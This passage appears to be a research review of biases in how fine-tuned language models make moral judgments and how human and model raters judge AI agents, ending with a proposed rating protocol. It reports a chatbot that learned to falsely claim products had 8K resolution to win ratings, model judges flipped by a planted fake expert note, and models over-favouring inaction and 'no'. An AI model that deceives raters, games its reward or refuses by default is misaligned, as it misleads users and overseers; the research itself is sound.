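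The table shows the average ratings. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Pretrained: harm | Pretrained: help | Gap | Fine-tuned: harm | Fine-tuned: help | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.63 | 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
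| Gemma 2 2B | 3.56 | 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

The gap is at most about half a point in the pretrained models and at least 1.6 points in the tuned ones. The three model families come from different companies that use different tuning methods, so one company's instructions can't explain the pattern.

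For comparison, 22 people who rated 20 of the scenarios in another study averaged 7.62 for harm and 4.47 for help, a gap of 3.15. Raimondi and colleagues treat this as a rough reference point, partly because repeated answers from one model are not like independent answers from different people. The human sample is also small. The two larger Gemma models have larger gaps than the human raters, the smallest Gemma has roughly the same gap, and the Llama and Mistral models have about half of it. It would be hard to explain why Gemma's gap is about twice Llama's if the models had simply absorbed a habit that nearly all raters share.

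The pretrained models' small gaps are also less informative than they look. A model that picked whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random would average 5 for both kinds of side effect, and the pretrained 8B Llama averaged 5.59 and 5.35. It may have judged harm and help evenhandedly, or it may have mostly ignored the scenario. This Llama was capable enough to answer 63% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 68% for the tuned version, but picking a correct answer is a different task from rating someone's intention on a scale. Showing the pretrained models a few rated examples first would have been a fairer test.

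### Undoing the tuning at one layer

Raimondi and colleagues also looked for the effect inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a set of numbers, called activations, to the next. The researchers ran a scenario through the pretrained version and recorded its activations at one layer. They replaced the tuned version's activations at the same layer with these and let the rest of the tuned model finish the answer. They repeated this for every layer.

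With the best choice of layer, the gap fell from 1.60 to 0 in the 8B Llama, from 1.67 to 0 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in the 9B Gemma. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the bias is located in a small set of middle-to-late layers and that developers could remove it without retraining the model.

The experiment is good evidence that the gap depends on something that tuning changed. It is weaker evidence about where in the model the bias is, because copying in the pretrained version's activations replaces everything the tuned layers had computed up to that point, including the effects of anything they had learned about answering rating questions.

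Mistral's scores on other tests suggest that the swap reversed other effects of fine-tuning besides the bias. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, the tuned version scored 56%, the patched version 46% and the pretrained version 43%. On MMLU, the patched version scored 59%, the same as the pretrained version and six points higher than the tuned one. Gains and losses across four benchmarks nearly canceled out, so the average understates how much the model changed. The pattern was less clear in Llama, which kept nearly all of its tuned score on TruthfulQA.

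### Advice that favors doing nothing

Omission bias has also been compared before and after fine-tuning, in research on what models advise people to do. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four studies. In the first, four models and 285 people chosen to represent the US population responded to 22 dilemmas. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). Thirteen of the dilemmas were moral, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

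In the moral dilemmas, the models favored inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting broke a moral rule. In the other dilemmas, the models looked more altruistic than people, but this depended on which option required action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates a job that helps many people. Participants chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant changing nothing.

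In the second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas so that the same choice was sometimes a "yes" and sometimes a "no". The omission bias remained, and most of the models, unlike the people, also leaned toward "no" regardless of which choice it meant. Depending on how the question is worded, such a model can advise someone against leaving a phone call to help a roommate or against staying on the call.

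The third study used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and compared the models with 491 people. Both biases appeared again. Changing which answer was "yes" shifted people's choices by 4.6 percentage points on average, according to 404 Media, and the models' choices by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one that was only pretrained, Meta's chat version, and Centaur, which researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chat version showed both biases strongly, while the pretrained version and Centaur did not.

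Centaur had also learned to answer questions of this kind, so if any such training were enough to bring out a bias hidden in the pretraining text, Centaur should have shown it too. The content of the tuning therefore seems to matter. Centaur learned from choices people had made themselves, whereas a chat model learns partly from what people think a chatbot should say. Maier told Dolan that training toward what the company and its users considered good chatbot behavior had caused the biases. The fourth study fits this explanation, but it covers one model family and doesn't separate users' judgments from the company's rules.

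### Raters, rules or wording

People in these studies didn't habitually answer "no", so the models can't have picked up this habit by copying an ordinary human bias from their raters. A safety rule that favors caution is a more plausible source. A model trained to turn down doubtful requests may learn that "no" is usually the safe answer. The same training could make the model prefer inaction, since advice to do nothing seldom looks dangerous.

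Raters could still have played a part. Someone who would confront a dishonest colleague might give a higher rating to a chatbot that advises against it, because bad advice from a machine seems worse than no advice. The model would then have learned what raters expect from chatbots, which may differ from how they judge people. An agent that has learned to prefer inaction might leave a full disk alone whether it learned this from raters or from a rule.

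Caution explains the side-effect effect less convincingly, because it isn't obviously safer to rate Bill's intention at 10 than at 7. But training a model to condemn harm might produce the effect. The tuned 9B Gemma averaged 9.92 out of 10 for harmful side effects, compared with 7.62 for people, so it must have given nearly all 40 of them the top score. Its ratings look more like a blanket reaction to harm than a judgment about each person's aims.

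Developers could test these explanations by saving a copy of the model after each stage of tuning and asking every copy the same questions. If the gap appeared after the demonstrations and before any ratings, raters could not have created it. Raimondi and colleagues leave the separate effects of demonstrations and ratings for future work, and the fourth study's comparison of three versions of Llama doesn't separate them either.

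Some of the measured bias might also come from the wording of the questions. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas changed when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments don't hold up. Raimondi and colleagues used one fixed prompt, so its wording may have affected the size of the gaps they measured. The wording is less likely to have created the gaps, because the prompt was the same for harm and help. Cheung and colleagues varied the wording, which is how they found the models' tendency to answer "no".

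A model that has one human habit may not have the others. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight experiments on moral and legal judgment with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. The models' answers matched people's more closely in some experiments than in others, and GPT-4 came closest overall.

### Newer and larger models

All the before-and-after comparisons used models from 2023 and 2024. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested omission bias in 13 tuned models, some of them much newer, using 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting to be asked, and the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop the friend.

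Consistent answers would be "yes" and then "no" if they favor ending the deer's suffering, or "no" and then "yes" if they oppose killing it. A model that answers "no" both times has chosen inaction twice, although the deer lives in one version and dies in the other. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias. The table shows the results for nine of the models.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent answers |
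|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | under 1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |

Within each family, the larger model showed less omission bias, whereas in Raimondi and colleagues' study, the side-effect gap in Gemma grew with size. The two teams tested different generations of Gemma, but the results suggest that larger models don't become consistently more or less human. Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o chose to act both times slightly more often than they chose not to act both times, so neither showed a general preference for doing nothing.

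These percentages are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer 657 candidate questions from five philosophical viewpoints, and kept those on which the viewpoints supported opposite outcomes. The first eight models they tested answered "no" to both versions in 30% of the selected pairs, compared with about 12% in a sample of the rejected ones. "No" meant inaction in every question, so the test can't separate omission bias from a habit of answering "no". They also tested no pretrained versions of the models, so their results don't show where the bias comes from.

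When the eight models had to answer without explaining themselves, the share of double "no" answers was 30%. When Lee and colleagues asked them to think step by step first, that share fell to 14%, although double "yes" answers rose from 6% to 14%. Double "no" answers rose to 40% when the models were asked to give a tentative answer and then argue against it, and to 57% when they were asked to give a tentative answer and then imagine the reversed situation. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that commits to inaction early may go on to justify it. Many current models reason before they answer, so in normal use their share of double "no" answers may be closer to 14%.

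*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025) tested 52 models on dilemmas about driverless cars and found that updating a model did not necessarily bring its judgments closer to human ones. Results from the Llama and Gemma models of 2024 are therefore a poor guide to the size of these biases in today's agents, which could be larger or smaller. Outsiders can't easily check, because the companies with the strongest models seldom publish the pretrained versions.

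### Replacing the rater with a model

Replacing human raters with model judges may not avoid the problem, because a model judge is usually a fine-tuned language model and may have the same habits as people. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with car crashes. In their first study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read a news report about a partly automated car that killed a pedestrian. In one version the human driver had caused the crash, and in the other the automated system had. The researchers started about 90 separate chats with each model for each version.

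GPT-4 blamed the automated system more than the human driver, with average ratings of 9.01 and 8.30 out of 10. In an earlier study with the same story, 325 Chinese participants gave average ratings of 7.92 and 7.42. The effect size is much larger for GPT-4 (*d* = 0.99, compared with 0.27 for people), mostly because its answers varied less, as the gaps in rating points are similar. GPT-3.5 showed no reliable difference between the two.

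The comparison is imperfect because the question about the machine covered the automated system "and its manufacturer", which gave readers a company to blame as well. But in a second study, GPT-4 also rated a driverless car's actions as more harmful and more wrong than a human driver's identical actions. The third study used a new crash story that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. This time both models and the human participants judged the machine driver more harshly.

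A judge that is equally harsh to all machines would still rank agents correctly, because the extra blame would lower every agent's score by the same amount. But it would skew the results when developers compare agents with human workers or require a minimum score. Chu and colleagues collected their first study's data in 2023, so current judges may behave differently.

### Right answers with bad reasons

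A judge can resist outcome effects only if it notices a bad process behind a good result. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested something close to this by showing model judges 500 questions, each with two answers that reached the correct result. GPT-4 Turbo had earlier been used to replace the reasoning in the better answer with nonsense while keeping its conclusion, so a good judge should prefer the other answer.

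GPT-3.5 Turbo overlooked the broken reasoning in 35 of 100 cases beyond what chance would explain, and GPT-4o in 1. The five judges from 2026 all did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo but no better than GPT-4o, overlooking between 2 (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 10 (Gemini 3.8 Flash).

The flaws were also very easy to spot. One answer uses unicorn horns and a dragon's scale to work out the price of a pen. When an agent deletes a folder without checking whether anyone needs it, the flaw is much less obvious, so judges would probably miss more flaws of that kind. And because both answers were correct, the test doesn't show whether a judge would rate the same reasoning lower after a bad result. Testing that would be cheap, since the 2026 judges cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 judgments in this study, although records of agent runs are much longer than these answers and would cost more to judge.

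Emotional tone affected the judges far more than bad reasoning did. Rewriting an answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful changed between 29 and 38 of 100 verdicts by the 2026 judges, beyond what chance would explain. Nearly all of this effect came from rewriting the better answer, which the judges then often rejected. Some of these verdicts may have been reasonable, because the original answers differed mainly in clarity and the rewriting may have made the better one less clear. Still, an agent that reports an accident in an alarmed or apologetic tone might lose marks for the tone as well as for the accident.

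Using several different judges may not help much, because they may make the same mistakes and so agree with one another, as raters with a shared habit do. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, a newer kind of judge that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. These models and the 2026 language models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, and the correlation between how strongly each prompt affected the two groups was 0.95.

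### Judges that can check for themselves

Some model judges can run code, open files and query databases to check what an agent did, instead of relying only on a record of its run. This ought to make them harder to mislead. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four such judges on five sets of agent tasks by adding a false note claiming that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached a verdict. The verdict in the note was always the opposite of the one the judge had given earlier.

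The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts a judge had originally gotten right. In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge opened the database, confirmed that all 200 rows were there, and failed the agent anyway. Even a hesitant remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models classify what had gone wrong, including Opus 4.7, which was also one of the judges being tested. In most of the reversals by the two Claude judges (67% for Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Opus 4.7), the judge had investigated properly and reached the right conclusion, then dropped it to agree with the note. These two judges were also more likely to give in when they had investigated for longer. Harder cases probably take longer to check and are easier to get wrong, so this doesn't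 show that investigating made the judges worse.

On four of the five sets of tasks, the note misled the judges more when it described a successful run as a failure than when it described a failed run as a success. The exception was a set of software repairs, where the record often included passing tests. If judges react to real bad news in the same way, an accountant's complaint about a missing folder could lower an agent's score more than a thank-you message would raise it. But this is a guess, because the complaint would be true and the judges in this study were asked only whether the task had succeeded, not to rate a decision.

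A one-line warning not to rely on earlier reviews reduced the damage considerably. For Sonnet 4.6, the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned fell from 18% to 5%. But the warning also reduced how often the note corrected a judge's wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it would probably work less well against misleading information that nobody had anticipated.

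## Trials of rating protocols

A one-line warning made model judges harder to mislead with a false note. Researchers have tried similar warnings on people who judge a decision after it has gone badly, such as jurors in accident cases and doctors reviewing each other's work. Their position is much like that of a rater reading a finished run, so the trials suggest how a developer might design a rating protocol.

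### Warnings about hindsight

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a drawbridge in Duluth. For $100,000 a year, the city could hire an operator to watch the bridge in winter, when no boats use it. Without an operator, ice and debris might block the river and cause a flood costing $1 million. Hiring the operator was therefore worthwhile if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. One group heard the evidence as a planning committee, and 24% wanted to hire the operator. Another group heard it as jurors after a flood, and 57.7% held the city liable for not hiring one.

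A third group also served as jurors, but the judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of ways events could have gone differently. In this group, 56.0% held the city liable. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a drop of 20 percentage points. But Kamin and Rachlinski also cite earlier studies in which neither warnings nor rewards for unbiased answers helped.

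Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, suspected that warnings about hindsight bias came too late, after people had already learned what happened. In the study, 132 online participants read about a prank that gave an elderly man a heart attack, or about a political speech after which supporters killed two congressmen. Half were first warned that people overestimate the likelihood of things they know happened. On average, participants rated the likelihood that the defendant's behavior would lead to injury at 56.0% without the warning and 41.9% with it.

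Nobody in the study made an estimate without knowing about the injury, so the lower figure doesn't establish that the warning worked. It may be closer to what people would have said beforehand, or people may have taken the warning as a hint to give a smaller number and overcorrected. A rater who responded that way would raise the scores of careless agents as well as unlucky ones.

The strength of the warning may matter too. Conklin describes a trial in which people judged an auditor's decisions. Defining hindsight bias for them made no difference, but a longer text made a difference when it added that it was "certainly inappropriate and unfair" to use information the auditor hadn't had. Developers can easily add a warning to the top of a rating form, but the evidence is too mixed for them to rely on that alone.

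### Giving people the odds

Warnings leave people to work out how likely the harm was. Kneer and Skoczeń tried three more specific remedies on the story of the strawberry farmer who skipped flood protection. In one experiment, 175 people estimated the chance of a flood before learning whether one happened, and answered all the questions after they found out. In another, with 321 people, some participants read both possible endings before learning which occurred. In the last, 169 people read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5%.

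The table shows how much the flood raised blame and punishment, as Cohen's *d*, without and with each remedy.

| Remedy | Blame: without | Blame: with | Punishment: without | Punishment: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the risk before learning the result | 0.70 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| Read both possible endings | 0.94 | 0.48 | 1.22 | 0.44 |
| Read an expert's statement of the risk | 0.70 | 0.38 | 1.18 | 0.63 |

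Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that the expert's statement worked best. It reduced the difference in how likely people thought the flood had been from 0.66 to 0.10. For blame, however, reading both endings worked about as well. They repeated everything with a story about a driver who speeds through an intersection on a usually deserted highway. There, the expert's statement reduced the effect on blame only from 0.52 to 0.40, while reading both endings left no detectable effect. When they pooled the two stories, both remedies reliably reduced the effect on blame (*p* = .027 for the expert and .009 for the endings).

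Estimating the risk first did not significantly reduce the effect on blame (*p* = .337), and in the driving story the effect was slightly larger. This is likely because these participants assigned blame after learning the result, when they were free to revise their view of the risk. A rating form could have raters score the decision before they see the result and then lock the score.

People didn't fully accept the expert's estimate either. More than half still put the chance of a flood above 5%. The outcome also still had some effect on blame, just as outcomes still swayed Baron and Hershey's students, who also knew the odds. Stating the risk mainly corrects hindsight bias, so we can't expect it to remove a direct reaction to the harm.

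Somebody has to supply the number for an agent's run. If a developer hears from the accountant before estimating how often old folders turn out to matter, the hindsight bias has moved from the rater to the developer. A count from past clean-ups would be safer, or an estimate by someone who hasn't seen how the run ended. Mistakes in this number also matter more than one rater's mistakes, because every rater uses it. Kneer and Skoczeń similarly urge courts to choose the experts who provide such estimates carefully, because they have so much influence.

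### Hiding the result

Medicine has the clearest evidence that experts should not know the results when they rate decisions. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 real cases in which an anesthetic had injured a patient. For each, they wrote a copy that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They randomly divided the originals and copies between two sets and had 112 anesthesiologists rate the care.

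Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. The raters were anesthesiologists judging their own specialty, so expertise did not prevent this effect.

Thinking harder doesn't seem to help much either. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), 62 supervisors graded diagnoses by doctors in training. In one case, the trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient recovers in one version, but in the other has a clot and gets worse. On the Dutch scale from 1 to 10, where 6 is a pass, the same decisions averaged 6.26 when patients recovered and 5.25 when they didn't.

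The supervisors then wrote down what the trainee had done well and badly and graded the case again, but their grades didn't change. About 97% of their points concerned the process of diagnosis rather than the result, so a reader would hardly have guessed that results had moved the grades by a full point. A developer who asks raters to justify their scores could be misled in the same way.

These experiments compare bad results with better ones. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) added a group that saw no result, so it directly tests the effect of hiding the result. In the study, 191 Dutch doctors judged four emergency cases, chosen to range from excellent to poor care. The table shows the share of doctors who called the care adequate in the three cases where the result made a difference.

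| Case | Quality of care, as defined in advance | Bad result | No result shown | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Good | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma | Below average | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain | Poor | 5% | 8% | 24% |

When doctors saw the results, they rated good care that ended badly about the same as below-average care that ended well (44% and 43%). When they didn't see the results, their ratings clearly separated the three levels of care. Hiding the result mostly removed a penalty for bad luck in the abdominal pain case and mostly removed credit for good luck in the chest pain case. Hiding results from people who rate AI agents would likewise remove credit for shortcuts that happened to work. A developer could easily overlook the need for this correction because people rarely complain about a run that ended well.

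In the fourth case, a headache with excellent care, the result had no effect on the doctors' ratings. Plaum and colleagues suggest that all the doctors recognized that the bad result was rare. If so, results may distort ratings most when the decision was debatable and the risk unclear, as with an old folder.

Hiding results can also show how a problem looked to people who weren't searching for it. In a lawsuit described in *Objective Determination of Standard of Care*, expert witnesses said that images of a patient's spine showed two fractures and slightly widened joints. Thirty-one radiologists then read the images without knowing about the lawsuit or what had happened to the patient. Nineteen found one of the fractures, and none found the other fracture or the widened joints. Carelessness alone doesn't explain the misses, because 30 of the 31 found everything in a comparison case, according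 to HealthDay's *Blinded Radiologists, Expert Witnesses Differ in Conclusions*. But the expert witnesses were paid for their part in the dispute, so knowing the result may not fully explain what they saw.

Deleting the last line of a record is not enough to hide the result. Courts have considered splitting trials so that jurors decide whether the defendant was negligent before they hear about the injury. Conklin notes that tests of this idea have had mixed results, and that jurors can guess there was an injury because there is a trial. Raters could similarly guess that a run went badly if they only saw runs that customers had complained about. MPL Association's *Bias in Radiology Litigation* describes a solution for radiology in which the disputed images are disguised as a routine new case. A developer could do the same by mixing the accountant's run into a batch of ordinary ones.

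Long runs pose a harder problem because the results of early decisions show up in later steps. For example, a rater who reads to the end will see the agent restoring a file it shouldn't have deleted. To judge the deletion without this knowledge, the rater would have to read a record that stops just before the command takes effect. This method works for a few important decisions per run but would be very slow for every step.

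### Behavior that only looks good

The main objection to hiding results is that raters may reward agents for seeming competent. An agent that writes a confident report can get a high score from a rater who never learns the report was wrong. If developers train on such scores, they teach the agent to write confident reports.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with shopping advice. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer could not. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution, ask the chatbot about the options, then buy one or leave. The researchers scored the customer's actual benefit. A product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option.

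A large language model played the customers and also rated the chatbot during training. In the usual arrangement, the model compared two conversations before the customer found out whether the product was suitable. As training went on, the ratings rose and the customers' benefit fell. In one run, the average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 while the average benefit dropped to −0.71. The chatbot had learned to falsely claim that televisions had 8K resolution.

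Liang and colleagues' remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows raters the simulated consequences of conversations before they compare them. After each conversation, a language model simulates what the customer does and what follows, such as discovering that the television lacks 8K. With this change, the average benefit rose to 0.18, and the chatbot admitted when no product met the requirement. The rating was lower, at 0.41, but it was no longer high despite a bad purchase.

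The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. Customers still averaged a benefit of 0.12 when the small chatbot model also served as the simulator. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulation doesn't take the conversation into account, so the chatbot's sales talk can't influence it the way it can influence what a rater expects to happen. The chatbot therefore can't exploit errors in the simulation.

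Two hundred people then used the finished chatbots. Before learning whether their purchase was suitable, they rated the two about equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained the usual way and 3.69 for the one trained with the new method. Once they knew, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. They chose to return the product 64% of the time after advice from the first chatbot and 23% after advice from the second.

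This is strong evidence that results can expose a fault that raters would otherwise miss. But the training ratings came from a language model rather than human raters. Luck also played almost no part, because the chatbot knew whether each television had the feature, so a customer's disappointment was real evidence about the advice. If an agent checks a year-old folder before deleting it and has no way to know that an accountant will need it, the accountant's need is much weaker evidence about the decision to delete it.

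### No results, one result or twenty

Whether raters should see the result depends on what they can find out without it. If a log contains every check an agent made, raters can judge the decision better without the result, which adds little except luck. But when raters have to take the agent's word for something, as the customers did, the result may be the only way to catch a false claim.

Many runs involve both problems. Suppose the agent reports that it "confirmed the folder is unused". The rater can check this against the log, which shows whether the agent searched for programs that use the folder. Hiding the accountant's message doesn't require hiding the log, and a rater who sees only the agent's summary should not be asked to judge its decisions. But if the agent also says the folder can be restored later, the rater may not be able to tell from the log whether that is true. The developer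 could test this in a copy of the system and show the rater the result.

When the result of an agent's choice depends partly on chance, a developer could show raters several possible results instead of one. In the earlier example, asking first always gains 5, while deleting gains 10 but loses 100 in 5% of cases. Raters who saw one result preferred deleting in 95% of pairs. If a rater instead sees 20 results of deleting in their true proportions, with 19 gains of 10 and one loss of 100, the average is (190 − 100) / 20 = 4.5. This is less than the 5 gained by asking, so a rater who goes by the average will prefer asking.

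Choosing the 20 results so that their proportions match the risk would work better than drawing them at random. About 36% of random sets contain no loss, and raters who saw those would still prefer deleting. Slightly larger random sets can be even worse. With 23 results, one loss leaves the average at 5.2, so raters would prefer asking only if they saw at least two losses, and 32% of sets contain that many.

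Like stating the risk, this method depends on the developer estimating the risk correctly. If the true risk is 5% but the developer shows one loss in 25, deleting averages 5.6 and looks better than asking. Raters might also fix on the single disaster and ignore the 19 harmless endings. Kneer and Skoczeń's success with two possible endings is encouraging, but their participants weren't weighing proportions, and none of these trials tested a larger set.

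### Remedies for side effects and omissions

All of these studies looked at how outcomes affect people's judgments. For side effects and omissions, the most useful clues come from experiments that tried to explain the habits, not correct them.

Guglielmo and Malle's finding about the chairman supports asking raters separately what an agent was trying to do and what it expected to happen. Willemsen and Reuter's finding about matched rules supports giving raters a written list of the agent's duties. Neither study had people rate AI agents, and a remedy that works for a short story could fail when the evidence is hard to find in a log.

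A list of duties would also help raters notice omissions they would otherwise overlook. Raters who are asked "Did the agent do anything wrong?" look at the commands in the log, while those asked "Which warnings appeared, and what did the agent do about each one?" look for the failed backup. A developer could also have a program mark every warning in advance, but raters might then treat each marked line as a fault, including warnings that a sensible agent would ignore.

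### A protocol for the deleted folder

The remedies can be combined into one form for rating the agent that deleted the old folder. In the table, "tested elsewhere" means researchers tried the step on people judging other people, and "untested" means none of the trials described here covers the step.

| Step | What the rater sees or does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hide the result | Reads the run up to the deletion, in a batch that also contains ordinary runs | Tested elsewhere: doctors' ratings matched the quality of care better |
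| 2. State the risk | Reads that about 1 in 20 such folders turns out to be needed | Tested elsewhere: reduced the effect of results on blame but didn't remove it |
| 3. Ask what the agent failed to do | Lists any warning it ignored and any check or question it skipped | Untested |
| 4. Rate the decision | Scores the deletion against the alternatives, such as asking or archiving; the form then locks the score | Wording tested on AI raters, with no reliable effect; locking untested |
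| 5. Reveal the result | Learns that the accountant needed the folder | Tested on AI raters: exposed false advice from a chatbot |
| 6. Rate the result separately | Scores the harm to the company on its own scale | Untested as a way to protect the decision score |

Raters learn the risk before they score the decision because they would otherwise each guess it differently. They answer the question about omissions before they learn the result, because anyone who has heard from the accountant will think of asking the accountant. They also answer it before scoring the decision, so that they can count a skipped check against the agent.

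The wording in step 4 has the weakest support, because a similar question made no reliable difference in the van experiments. But in this protocol the rater hasn't seen a result that could sway them, so the wording matters less.

The evidence for step 5 comes from Liang and colleagues' 200 participants, who rated a chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable. The drop in ratings from 3.74 to 2.65 shows why a developer shouldn't hide results permanently. But the participants were rating advice they had received themselves, and they weren't asked to judge the chatbot's decisions separately from their disappointment.

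Sometimes a result reveals a real mistake that the rater missed, and changing the score is what Nobes and colleagues call rational updating. The form could therefore let the rater add a note after step 5, citing the log line that supports the change. A second rater who doesn't know the result could then decide whether that line justifies a lower score. If the only new evidence is that the accountant needed the folder, the decision score stays the same.

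The two scores also have different uses. The decision score is suited to training agents and comparing those that faced different luck. The company can use the result score to see what the agent cost it. If a developer adds the two scores together before training, luck will again affect how the agent is trained.

For the shared server, the rater would also ask in step 4 what the agent was trying to do to the other team and what it expected to happen. In step 6, the rater would record the hours that team gained or lost, on a scale with equal room for both. For the backup, the rater would need to know before step 3 whether watching it was part of the agent's job.

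### Auditing raters with matched copies

A developer can test whether raters have these habits, and whether a new form removes them, by using Caplan and colleagues' design, which is easy to adapt. The developer takes a real run, makes a copy that differs in one respect, and randomly assigns each rater to one of the two versions.

To test for outcome effects, the developer uses copies that differ only in the last message, in which the accountant either asks for the folder or doesn't write. If the log is complete, the decision scores should be about the same. To test for the side-effect effect, the developer has the clean-up slow the other team's work in one copy and speed it up in the other. Raters' answers about what the agent was trying to do should match across the two copies, but their overall scores should differ. To find out whether raters deduct more for harm than they add for help,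 the developer needs a third copy with no side effect.

Acts and omissions are harder to match. Suppose the agent's command breaks the backup in one copy, while in the other the agent sees a warning that the backup has failed and doesn't report it. A lower score for the first may mean that raters judge acts more harshly, or only that some of them missed the warning. Once raters have scored the copy, the form should ask them what happened to the backup, so that the developer can separate those who excused the omission from those who didn't notice it. The developer should also decide beforehand whether the act and the omission should be scored alike.

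The number of raters depends on how small a skew the developer wants to catch. A standard formula gives the number needed per version to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, which is 0.3 points if scores on a five-point scale typically vary by one point:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 175

Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations would require 63 raters per version, and detecting one of 0.2 would require 392. With 175 per version, the margin of error is about plus or minus 0.2 standard deviations, so if the measured difference were zero, a large skew would be very unlikely, but a small one would still be possible.

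The same raters can take part in all three tests, each rating one copy from each test, so 350 people are enough if every test has two versions, or 525 if the side-effect test has three.

Spreading these ratings over many runs is better than collecting them all on one, because the result may not skew ratings in every case. It made no difference in one of Plaum and colleagues' four cases, and Caplan and colleagues found a significant effect in 15 of their 21 pairs. A developer who tested only a run like the headache case would wrongly conclude that the raters were unbiased. With 175 ratings per version spread over 20 runs, each version of each run gets about nine. That is too few to measure the skew in any one run reliably but enough to estimate the average.

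Each rater could also score several runs, which reduces the number of raters needed. Van Sassen and colleagues gave each supervisor six different cases, three that ended well and three that ended badly, and varied which cases ended badly from one supervisor to the next. With this design, 62 supervisors were enough to detect a difference of one grade. The analysis then has to account for some raters being stricter than others.

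Raters shouldn't know which runs belong to the audit. Plaum and colleagues told the doctors in their study only that it was about how they would evaluate common cases. A developer can hide the audit by mixing the copies into the normal queue. The scores for the copies must stay out of the training data, because the copies include events that never happened.

Testing whether the new form works better than the old one takes many more ratings, because the developer has to compare two measurements of the skew, each with its own random error. If the old form has a skew of 0.3 standard deviations and the new one halves it, detecting that improvement with the same reliability takes about 1,400 ratings for each version under each form, or roughly 5,600 in all. A small pilot that finds no significant improvement would therefore be weak evidence against the new form.
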